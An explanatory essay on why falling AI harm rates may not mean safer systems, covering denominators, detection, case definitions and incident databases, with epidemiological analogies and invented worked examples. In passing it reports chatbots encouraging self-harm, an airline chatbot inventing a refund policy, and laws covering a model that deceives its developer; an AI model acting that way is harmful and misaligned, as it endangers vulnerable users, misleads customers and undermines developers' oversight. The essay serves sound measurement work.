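# Do falling AI harm rates show safer systems? Detection, case mix and rates with stated denominators

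## What a harm rate measures and how it can fall without safer systems

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the amount of activity that could have produced them, over a stated period. Examples include deaths per hundred million miles driven and blood clots per thousand operations. Companies, insurers and researchers have begun to publish such rates for artificial intelligence, and some of the rates are falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites an index in which incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. That fall alone doesn't show that the systems became safer, because a rate can also fall when people look less hard for harm, when reports come in late, or when people use the systems differently.

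Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. *Lesson 6*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), teaches outbreak investigators not to immediately trust a jump in reported cases. New reporting procedures, a changed case definition, greater public awareness, better diagnosis or a sudden change in population size can each produce one with no change in the disease. Even one new doctor who reports more consistently can raise the count. The reverse of any of these changes can make reported cases fall.

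### The parts of a rate

A harm rate divides a count of harms (the numerator) by the number of occasions, people or units of use over which they were counted (the denominator). In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) gives four possible explanations for a doubling of reported AI harms in a year: the systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Using a rate rules out only the last explanation. Changes in reporting and detection still affect the rate, so it needs almost as much suspicion as a raw count.

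The denominator should measure exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For a car, miles driven closely approximate exposure. For a chatbot that might encourage self-harm, exposure is the number of conversations in which users bring up suicide, and the total number of conversations is a poor substitute.

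Exposure usually includes cases with different levels of risk. A stratum is a group of cases with similar risk, such as an age band, a city or a type of use, and the case mix is the share of exposure (or of cases) in each stratum. Ascertainment, or detection, is noticing and recording a harm. The detection probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ever appears in the data, and the reporting delay is the time between the harm and its appearance there.

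These parts fit together in one identity. Within a stratum, the harms that occur equal the exposure times the true harm per unit of exposure. Multiplying by the detection probability gives the harms that will reach the data sooner or later, and multiplying again by the fraction reported so far gives the harms in the data today. Adding up the strata and dividing by total exposure yields:

**observed rate = sum over strata of (share of exposure × true harm per exposure × detection probability × fraction reported so far)**

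Only the second factor describes how dangerous the system is.

### Six ways to halve the same rate

An invented chatbot handles ten million conversations a year. Three million concern a personal crisis and lead to harm at a rate of 110 per million. The other seven million are routine and lead to harm at a rate of 10 per million. That makes 330 harms in crisis conversations and 70 in routine ones, or 400 in all. Half of these are detected, and all reports of them have arrived, so the record holds 200 harms and the observed rate is 20 per million conversations. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

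| What changes | From → to | Harms that occur | Harms on record | Observed rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | – | 400 | 200 | 20 |
| True harm per exposure | halves in both strata | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Case mix | crisis share 30% → 10% | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Detection probability | 50% → 25% | 400 | 100 | 10 |
| Fraction reported so far | all → half | 400 | 100 | 10 |
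| Definition of harm | half the recorded harms no longer qualify | 400 (old definition) | 100 | 10 |
| Denominator | 10 million → 20 million units counted | 400 | 200 | 10 |

The published figure is the same in all six cases, and only the first is a safer system.

The change in case mix is harder to interpret because harms really did drop from 400 to 200, but a user in crisis faces the same risk as before. If the missing users turned to another company's chatbot, the harm probably moved there too. Case mix affects disease figures in the same way. Early in the pandemic, Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues (2020) observed in *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* that the overall risk of death from Covid-19 depends heavily on the ages of the people infected. The usual remedy is a standardised rate, the overall rate that would result if the case mix stayed at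 a fixed reference.

Detection matters a lot for AI harm rates because the public record rests largely on journalism. Mengesha and colleagues draw on two collections of news reports. Contributors and editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gathers reports automatically. Both over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss most slow or private harms. If news editors lose interest in chatbot stories, the count drops even when the number of harms hasn't changed.

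Poor detection does not by itself distort a trend. If one harm in ten is recorded in each of two years, the ratio between the two years' rates is unaffected. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than levels, and they rightly add that the measurement protocol must stay fixed. The case mix must also stay the same. Where crisis conversations are detected more often than routine ones, a shift towards routine use lowers average detection even if monitoring does not change.

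Because the factors multiply, a modest change in each can produce a large change in the observed rate. If true harm, detection and the fraction reported each drop by a fifth, the observed rate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of its old value, so harm appears to have almost halved when it has fallen by only a fifth. Changes can also cancel each other out. If a developer halves the true harm and doubles the detection probability in the same year, the observed rate stays the same.

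The identity does not cover the last two rows of the table, because it assumes that "harm" and "exposure" mean the same thing in both periods. An exercise in the CDC lesson shows how changing the definition of harm can affect the number of cases. In 1989 a new syndrome of severe muscle pain appeared, and health officials first defined a case by a white-cell count of at least 2,000 with no other known cause. Later they lowered the threshold to 1,000 and required disabling muscle pain. Four of the seven patients in the exercise meet each definition, but the second definition excludes one of the original four and adds another patient. The number of cases stayed the same only because the two changes offset each other. The lower threshold alone would have given five cases, and the pain requirement alone three.

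Counting units that add no opportunity for harm inflates the denominator. Santoro notes that a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs from AI models, most of them in the background where no clinician looks. A hospital that switched from counting stays to counting outputs would divide its harm rate by several hundred. The rate per output also falls gradually if the software produces more background outputs per patient each year while patients are harmed as often as before. The extra outputs affect the calculation like a new stratum with zero harm, but no patient's exposure has changed.

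### Two kinds of ratio

Every rate so far has had a measure of use as its denominator, such as conversations, miles or operations. A second kind of ratio has a count of harms as its denominator. An introductory formula sheet from the University of Washington gives both kinds. The incidence rate divides new events by the person-time at risk, and case fatality divides deaths by the total number of cases. In practice, the case fatality rate (CFR) is deaths divided by *detected* cases. Its counterpart for AI is the severity share, the fraction of recorded incidents that are severe.

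Better detection of mild harms raises the number of recorded harms per use and lowers the share of them that are severe. Suppose ten million uses of a system produce 100 severe harms and 900 mild ones. If all the severe harms but only 300 of the mild ones are recorded, the rate is 40 recorded harms per million uses, and 25% of them are severe. Then the company adds a button for reporting problems, and every mild harm is recorded. The rate rises to 100 per million uses and the severe share falls to 10%, although the system is exactly as dangerous as before.

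The best evidence for the first effect comes from hospitals. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 US hospitals. They sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often doctors ordered scans that can reveal a blood clot. The group that scanned least averaged 32 scans and 5.0 recorded clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 167 scans and 13.5 clots in the group that scanned most. Some of that gap may exist because hospitals with more clots have more reason to scan, and risk adjustment can only remove differences that show up in the data. But hospitals with higher quality scores also gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% of the time, against 93.3% in the group with the lowest scores) and still recorded more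 clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). More thorough scanning fits that result better than worse care does. Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, found the same pattern when they pooled studies of brain-injured patients on clot-preventing drugs. The share of patients with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively doctors screened, though that range comes from only six cohorts, which also differed in other ways.

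*Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) explains whether each error raises or lowers the CFR. Mild cases are the most likely to go unrecorded, so the CFR is higher among detected cases than among all cases, and the detected-case figure falls as testing widens. Late reports of deaths also lower it, because patients enter the denominator before their deaths can enter the numerator.

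Thyroid cancer in South Korea shows that the two kinds of ratio can move in opposite directions. Cheap ultrasound spread through the country's clinics, and *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that by 2012 the rate of new diagnoses was 12 times its 1999 level. Many of the extra tumours were small and would probably never have hurt anyone. Doctors then objected publicly to the screening, and diagnoses fell. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients through these years. New diagnoses per 100,000 people dropped from 91.9 in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. Deaths from the cancer per 1,000 patient-years, a measure similar to the CFR, fell from 1.94 among patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed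 in 2013, then rose to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018.

The second series may have changed because the number of harmless tumours counted in the denominator rose sharply and then fell. That is a simpler explanation than Korean treatment improving greatly and then collapsing, which is what someone who saw only this series would conclude. Kim and colleagues are not certain that it explains everything. They raise the possibility that doctors have begun to miss dangerous cancers, and they cannot rule this out because their database lacks tumour stage.

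Severity shares are already used as evidence of safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents anaesthesia as a model for AI insurance, partly because the share of malpractice claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. That fall alone could mean that anaesthesia became safer or that more patients claimed for small injuries. The drop in the death rate over the same period, from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, is better evidence because an increase in minor claims cannot produce it.

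Confusing harms per conversation with the severe share of incidents reverses the conclusion. If a developer installs a better monitor and its recorded harms per conversation then fall by 30%, the true fall is larger, other things being equal, because the better monitor catches more of the harms that occur. But if the severe share of recorded incidents falls by 30% after the same upgrade, the monitor alone could have caused the fall by recording more trivial cases. Many people learned from Covid-19 that wider testing makes a disease look milder. If they apply that lesson to harms per conversation, they will dismiss the stronger kind of evidence and miss the worrying case, in which a company cuts its monitoring and its harm rate falls.

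### The rate and the total

A rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many people came to harm. If the invented chatbot's routine conversations grow from 7 million to 27 million, while its crisis conversations stay at 3 million and its safety and detection don't change, the observed rate halves from 20 per million to 10. Yet the number of harms that occur rises from 400 to 600.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate a similar pattern among US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, such conversations roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew about 1.7 times, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure therefore fell to around 0.55 of its earlier level, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. They label this combination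 "Mitigating" and warn that absolute harm can still be large and growing when the label applies. The rate helps people decide whether to use a chatbot, but the total is more useful for deciding how many crisis counsellors a country needs.

Neither number shows how bad each harm was. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents its falling incident rate alongside signs that the largest losses are growing. Its examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company alleges that false AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A few prominent cases cannot establish a trend, but expected losses can rise even as incidents become rarer. If incidents per use fall by half and the average loss triples, the expected loss per use rises by half.

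### Who acts on these figures

Governments decide how strict their rules should be partly on the basis of such numbers. Kobayashi and colleagues note that high estimates of the CFR for SARS, around 17% in Hong Kong in 2003, led authorities to contain it early. They also warn that the crude ratio rises early in an epidemic because deaths lag behind cases, and that this rise should not be mistaken for the virus becoming deadlier. A regulator who misreads an AI harm rate could relax safeguards after monitoring has worsened, or clamp down on a firm that has just started to monitor properly.

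*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers should tie premiums to a customer's volume of AI use, so the price would depend directly on expected harm per unit of use. If an insurer treats a fall in the harm rate as a safety improvement when part of it comes from weaker detection or from claims still to arrive, it will undercharge and find out when the claims come in.

Demand for exposure-adjusted figures seems widespread. Of 44 AI risk and safety professionals who answered a questionnaire from Mengesha and colleagues, 80% said they would apply the group's methods directly. However, most respondents had also taken part in the group's consultations, and they were not a random sample.

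The public and the AI developers competing for its business face a problem that Bilimoria and colleagues found in hospitals. A patient who picks the hospital with the fewest recorded clots may be picking the one that scans least, and paying hospitals for low clot rates would reward it for not scanning. Similarly, an AI company that searches its conversation logs thoroughly will publish a higher harm rate than an equally safe rival that barely looks.

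## Defining the harm and choosing the denominator

Counting harms requires deciding which events qualify. Epidemiologists use a case definition, a written set of criteria for deciding whether a person has a disease. *Biases in COVID-19 Case and Death Definitions* explains that a narrow definition leaves out people who have the disease and a broad one includes people who don't. As with imperfect detection, counts based on either kind of definition can still show a trend if the definition stays the same.

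### A definition that changed overnight

On 11 February 2020 China reported 2,015 confirmed cases of Covid-19, and on 12 February it reported 15,151. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* attributes the jump to a new case definition. Until then a confirmed case required a positive PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. From 12 February, officials in Hubei, the province at the centre of the outbreak, also counted patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive test, while the rest of China kept the old rule.

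The wider definition also made the disease look less deadly, although the newly counted patients were in no less danger than they had been the day before. Mizumoto and Chowell (2020), in *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020*, counted 44,795 cases and 1,117 deaths up to 11 February, a crude CFR of 2.5%. Adding the 15,151 cases of 12 February and no further deaths lowers the ratio to 1.9%. If 12 February had instead added only as many cases as 11 February, again with no further deaths, the ratio would have fallen only to 2.4%.

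Mizumoto and Chowell ended their data on 11 February because of the change, and they warned that estimates using later data would be lower. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* included later data and adjusted for the jump. It compared seven editions of China's diagnostic criteria and found that only the fifth, which Hubei adopted on 12 February, had shifted the counts abruptly. Both methods require knowing when the change happened. An AI company also changes its case definition when it retrains the classifier it uses to flag harmful conversations, and unless it publishes the date, outsiders don't know which counts to exclude or adjust.

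Definitions also differ between places. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* covers the countries that reported the most cases. Of these, 92% used definitions that differed from the World Health Organization's, and 32% allowed a case to be confirmed without a laboratory test.

Between April 2020 and April 2022 China reported about 96,000 Covid cases and six deaths, or one death per 16,000 cases, while the United States reported one per 83. *Biases in COVID-19 Case and Death Definitions* attributes China's low figures in large part to very narrow definitions. Strict controls could explain why few people caught the virus, but hardly why so few of them died. A younger mix of patients may account for some of the gap. Leaving out mild cases would have raised the ratio of deaths to cases, so the definition of a Covid death probably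 matters most here.

### What counts as an AI incident

The AIID's editors count "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Near harm means behaviour that would have hurt someone in slightly different circumstances. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's driverless cars running red lights. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits "incident" to events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm a hazard. The OECD also lets each government decide which incidents and hazards to address, so national counts may diverge as Covid counts did.

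A Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco narrowly avoided a toddler on a crossing, and AIM's software classified the event as a hazard because nobody was hurt, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026). Under the AIID's wording, the same event is an incident. The AIID's editors apply that wording in practice. The database's *Incident 1541* (2026) concerns a Waymo car that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and stopped as a train approached, with no reported collision or injury. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so counting both gives a total 58% higher than counting incidents alone.

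AIM's software doesn't apply the OECD definition consistently. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) gathers dozens of articles, including several about a woman who found a man hiding in the boot of a Waymo taxi. The software labelled several Chinese-language reports of this event as incidents but one English-language report as a hazard, on the ground that no harm had occurred. A new version of the software could reclassify thousands of records, much as Hubei's new rule did, without any change to the published definition.

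A definition must also settle how many incidents a repeated failure counts as. Texas officials said that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in one school year. The AI Incident Database (AIID) records all 19 as *Incident 1300*, and AIM's record combines them with a case in which a car drove into a police standoff. The failure therefore counts as 19 dangerous manoeuvres, one AIID incident and, since nobody reported an injury, no people hurt. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty there, since the scandal could count as one incident or as one for every family.

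McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed filing repeats as "variants" of the first incident when the system, the cause and the kind of harm are the same. This makes sense for a catalogue, because editors can't investigate thousands of near-identical events one by one, but it distorts a rate. Suppose a chatbot has ten faults and each harms 100 people a year. Use then grows tenfold, and each fault harms 1,000. A database with one entry per fault holds ten entries both before and after, so incidents per use fall by 90% although each use is as dangerous as before. How far this affects the AIID is uncertain, because its editors have given separate entries to many crashes involving the same car models.

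*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from AIID, AIM and a third collection, and drops hazards. It counts a harmful event or continuous episode, together with any lawsuits and recalls that follow, as one incident. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, it keeps them separate, because a duplicate does less damage than a wrong merger that erases an incident. That is reasonable for coverage, but the count will contain duplicates, and their share may change from year to year.

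Legal definitions will not soon settle which harms to count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" in which harm has occurred. California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one has been hurt yet. An earlier version of New York's law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before legislators replaced it with California's definition. Because these laws cover different events, the total number of reports made under them would have no clear meaning.

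### A question with four blanks

Mengesha and colleagues avoid arguing over the word "incident" by making analysts write down a question first. Their format, SORT, stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [time]? The subject and opportunity define the denominator and the risk event defines the numerator. Two good questions in this form are:

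- Among people in the US whom state or local police arrest on a lead from facial recognition, how many do police arrest wrongly because the software misidentified them, per calendar year?
- Among airline customers who ask the airline's chatbot about refunds, how many receive a policy that the airline does not have, per quarter?

The facial-recognition question comes from Mengesha and colleagues, and the refund question is invented. Two people with the records could answer either question and get similar numbers.

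"Among people who use AI, how many suffer harm per year?" is a bad question. It doesn't specify the opportunity for harm, so a person who once asked for a recipe counts as much as one who takes medical advice from a chatbot every day. It also doesn't define harm, which could mean anything from an insult to a death. An analyst could produce almost any trend by choosing what to include, without breaking any stated rule.

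A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues use a language model to search incident records for matches to a question. They draw no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches, and they treat having many more partial matches than full ones as a sign that the question is too narrow. People can still disagree about which records match a written question. When three people sorted records on injuries from driverless cars, their average agreement on what fully matched was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Four people who sorted records on chatbots reached 0.68.

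### What to divide by

**The denominator should grow only when the opportunity for the harm grows.** A denominator fails this test if it moves after a change that exposes nobody to extra danger, such as longer answers or a new price list. The table applies the test to seven common choices. Tokens are the word fragments AI companies use to measure text.

| Denominator | What it misses | What inflates it |
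|---|---|---|
| Users | How often each person uses the system, and for what | Duplicate accounts and people who try it once |
| Messages | Whether the subject is dangerous, and harm that builds up over a long exchange | Splitting the same task into more, shorter messages |
| Conversations of the risky kind | Users who are at risk but never mention it | A looser rule for what counts as risky |
| Tokens | Who reads the text and what they do with it | Longer answers, hidden reasoning and background work by AI agents |
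| Spending | Free use and models that people run on their own computers | Higher prices |
| Decisions | Cases in which the system should have raised an alarm and didn't | Routine approvals that the AI did not influence |
| Miles | Road type, weather and traffic | Easy miles with few other road users |

Miles driven are the best denominator, and Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist. The crash count still needs care, because US crash reports cover only crashes above a set threshold. Spending is an unusual denominator because it can fall while use grows. If prices halve while use and harms stay the same, harms per dollar double.

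A denominator can also grow too slowly. For their facial-recognition question, Mengesha and colleagues found no count of searches by state and local police. They instead used the share of cities where police use the technology, which was 54 of 268 in a 2020 sample and, by extrapolation, about 27% in 2024. That share does not change when a department doubles its searches, and police searches on one commercial service did double in a year. Mengesha and colleagues left the question unclassified. The problem is worse in hiring. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, so the number of these companies using it can barely rise, even if the software rejects many more applicants. The right denominator is the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers do not have to disclose.

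Santoro's hardest case is healthcare, which has three candidate denominators. A hospital could count every output of its AI models, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Outputs capture all of the software's activity, but hospital records can't show which outputs contributed to an injury. Decisions are closer to the point where AI affects care. Most electronic health records don't mark them yet, but better logging could fix that. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but an encounter in which the AI played a trivial part counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

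The best denominator depends on the harm. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug on the software's advice, the opportunity for harm arose when the doctor received the recommendation, so AI-assisted decisions are the natural denominator. If the software overlooks a stroke, it makes no recommendation and there is no AI-assisted decision to count, so the number of patients screened is a better denominator. If a hospital divides missed strokes by AI-assisted decisions, the rate will be misleading because it will change with how often the software makes recommendations on other matters.

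Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate per decision cannot show that AI caused the bad outcomes, because showing this requires a comparison with care given without AI. He also wants hospitals to break the denominator down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group.

### One set of harms, three trends

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot sometimes gives bad advice about medicines, and a harm occurs when a user follows that advice and takes a dangerous dose. From one year to the next, the company gains many users who only want help with homework, and it switches to a model that writes long hidden reasoning before each answer. The company detects every harm in both years.

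| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Conversations about doses | 200,000 | 250,000 | +25% |
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | +100% |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 8 trillion | +700% |
| **Harms per 1,000 conversations about doses** | 0.5 | 0.8 | +60% |
| **Harms per million users** | 100 | 100 | none |
| **Harms per trillion tokens** | 100 | 25 | −75% |

All three rates are correct, but only the rate per conversation about doses shows whether the chatbot has become safer for people who ask about medicines. It has become more dangerous for them, unless this year's questions were harder. Most of the growth in the other two denominators came from homework users and hidden reasoning, which created no additional opportunities for an overdose.

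A company might still want the rate per user when it sets aside money for compensation, because that rate gives the chance that an average customer comes to harm in a year. The rate per token is hard to defend for this harm.

Even when the denominator is risky conversations, the rate depends on which conversations count as risky. If the company decides in the second year to include any conversation that mentions a medicine, the count might rise from 250,000 to 500,000. The rate would then drop to 0.4 per 1,000, turning a 60% increase into a 20% fall.

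### When attackers do not declare their attempts

The method fails for deliberate harm because there is no reliable record of exposure to use as the denominator. With accidental harm, people are exposed through ordinary use, which companies can record. But criminals "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and most people who ignore a scam never report it.

One of their questions is how many US residents exposed to investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices) lose money each year. Even the numerator, the number of victims, is poorly known. The AIID had 13 full matches for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but some entries describe whole waves of fraud, so the 21 could represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. The FBI first gave AI its own section in the 2025 figures,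 which include about 4,400 investment complaints that mention AI, so there is no earlier number for comparison. Older surveys suggest that only about one victim in twenty complains to a government body or consumer organisation.

The denominator should be the number of scam attempts that reach people, including those that fail. The number of American adults online, about 249 million, is easier to use, but it has been stable since 2023, so dividing by it reproduces the trend in the raw count. Suppose that losses to deepfake scams grew in line with all investment-fraud complaints, by a factor of 1.5. Harm per attempt would then have fallen by more than 60% if attempts quadrupled, but risen by 25% if attempts grew by a fifth. Security companies' estimates of the growth in deepfakes range from fourfold to fourteenfold, and they cover different things over different periods. Mengesha and colleagues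 suspect that attempts have grown faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams. They still leave the question unclassified, rightly, because the direction of the trend depends on how much attempts have grown, which nobody knows.

They reach the same conclusion about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. An annual report by the telecoms company Verizon shows recorded data breaches at such firms falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop probably reflects a change in who sent data to Verizon. Dividing breaches by recorded incidents doesn't help, since 87% of the large firms' recorded incidents were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. Firms seem to deal with failed attacks internally, so the ratio would stay close to one even if their defences improved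 greatly.

Even a perfect count of attempts would not show whether AI systems had become safer against misuse. Suppose a developer starts refusing requests to clone strangers' voices, and nine in ten voice scams stop as a result. Attempts and losses both fall by 90%, so losses per attempt do not change. If the fraudsters who get around the block are the most skilled, losses per attempt rise. Losses per resident would show the improvement, so population is a useful denominator here even though it barely changes. However, that rate cannot distinguish fewer attempts from warier targets.

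## Checking whether detection has changed

A company's published harm rate can fall because fewer of the harms reach its records, even if the company keeps its definition of harm fixed and chooses a sensible denominator. Epidemiologists call one version of this problem preferential ascertainment of severe cases: mild cases are the most likely to go unrecorded, which raises the case fatality rate (CFR). Suppose a virus infects 1,000 people and kills 10 of them, and officials record every death. The virus kills 1% of the people it infects, but the CFR is 5% (10 in 200) if tests find 200 of the infections and 2% (10 in 500) if they find 500.

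Finding 500 infections instead of 200 in the same population multiplies both the count and the recorded infections per head by 2.5. In the same way, an AI harm rate falls when detection gets worse.

Lipsitch and colleagues warn that the size of the bias can stay uncertain for a long time, because nobody knows at the start of an outbreak how many mild cases go undetected. Requiring a laboratory test for every case may not help, since doctors may test mainly the sickest patients. But a suspicion of poor detection can also be wrong. Some researchers attributed the high CFR of H5N1 bird flu to missed mild cases, and others later refuted this.

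### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

All the corrections that Lipsitch and colleagues list need data from outside the ordinary reporting system. One source is sentinel sites, a few clinics that count cases far more thoroughly than the rest. If sentinel clinics find 40 mild cases for each hospital admission and the country records 500 admissions, it probably had about 20,000 mild cases. The estimate depends on patients at the sentinel clinics resembling patients elsewhere.

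Another remedy is to survey a defined population. Researchers test blood from a sample of residents for antibodies, which reveal past infections with or without symptoms, and search thoroughly for deaths in the same population. An AI company can similarly have people read a random sample of conversations, including those its software did not flag. Because harmful conversations are rare, the sample must be large. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers must read a million to find about 100. They can reduce the work by sampling a larger share of the conversations that the software rates as suspicious than of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

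Sometimes almost everyone in a group gets tested. Japanese authorities did this in February 2020 with the roughly 3,700 people on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* and found about 700 infections, many in people without symptoms. The passengers were older than the general population, so researchers had to adjust their death rate for age before applying it elsewhere. Lipsitch and colleagues similarly suggest following healthy contacts of known patients and studying those who later test positive, because investigators list these contacts before anyone knows how ill they will become. An airline could do the same by taking every customer who asked its chatbot about refunds in one week and checking each answer against its actual refund policy.

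Researchers can also correct for detection that differs between groups. Moraga, Ketcheson and colleagues did this for Covid-19 in Spain in *Assessing the age- and gender-dependence of the severity and case fatality rates* (2020). They assumed that the virus had infected the same share of every age group and both sexes, and that tests had found every infection among men over 80, who had the most confirmed cases per head. On those assumptions, any group with fewer confirmed cases per head must have had undetected infections. For men in their twenties, the correction cut the case fatality rate from 0.399% to 0.036%, which implies that tests had found about one infection in eleven.

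Moraga and colleagues call their assumptions strong. If tests had missed half the infections among men over 80, every corrected figure would halve again. The assumption of equal infection across groups fits AI poorly, because a student and a pensioner use a chatbot for different things. An analyst would have to measure each group's exposure first and then assume equal harm per exposure, which is often what the analysis is meant to test.

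Capture-recapture uses two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If one list holds n₁ harms, another holds n₂ and m harms appear on both, the estimated total is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Suppose a newspaper archive lists 200 harms, an insurer's files list 150, and 60 appear in both. The archive then contains 60 of the insurer's 150 harms, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all harms, the total is 500. The two sources together list 290 different harms, so 210 would be in neither.

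The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a harm's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. AIID and AIM break this assumption because both rely on the news. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, of which 200 interest journalists, and each database picks up a random half of those 200 and none of the other 800. Each then holds 100 harms, with about 50 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 200. This is the number of newsworthy harms, so the estimate leaves out the other 800.

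If an analyst fails to recognise that two records describe the same event, m is instead too small and the estimated total too large. News reports and insurance claims are a better pair of sources than two news databases, although a lawsuit can cause the same harm to appear in both the news and the claims.

### How an AI harm reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to enter a public incident database. For each stage, the table adds an invented change that would lower the count without making any system safer.

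| Stage | What must happen | What could lower the count |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | AI moves into background work that customers never see |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises AI as the cause | Fake voices become too realistic to identify |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | A company deletes its logs sooner |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Companies settle more cases in secret |
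| Capture | The database picks up the report | A busy contributor loses interest |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Editors apply the rules more strictly |

A harm's chance of reaching the database is the product of its chances of passing each of the six stages. If 80% of harms pass each stage, 26% reach the database. If 70% pass each stage, only 12% do, so a drop of 10 percentage points at every stage cuts the share of harms recorded by more than half.

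Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases. In one, an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads online, and the company behind it issues a public statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No borrower can afford to challenge the model, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the problem. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that databases which define an incident as a single event will rarely include harms that build up over months or years.

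The AIID relies on people to submit articles, which editors then review. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of these submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they come across by chance, though some run searches or set up alerts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former editors. If two or three of them took other jobs, the number of new incidents recorded could fall noticeably.

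AIM's software receives clusters of articles about the same event from a news-intelligence service and uses language models to classify them. It groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so an article that appears later may enter the database as a new event. Coverage of a harm often continues for months as victims sue and journalists write longer pieces, so one harm can produce several records. Li and colleagues left AIM out of their study of 499 generative AI incidents partly because nobody reviews its entries by hand.

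More news attention can therefore raise the count even when the number of harms stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described no particular event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Records had grown almost tenfold, but there were too few distinct cases to show any trend.

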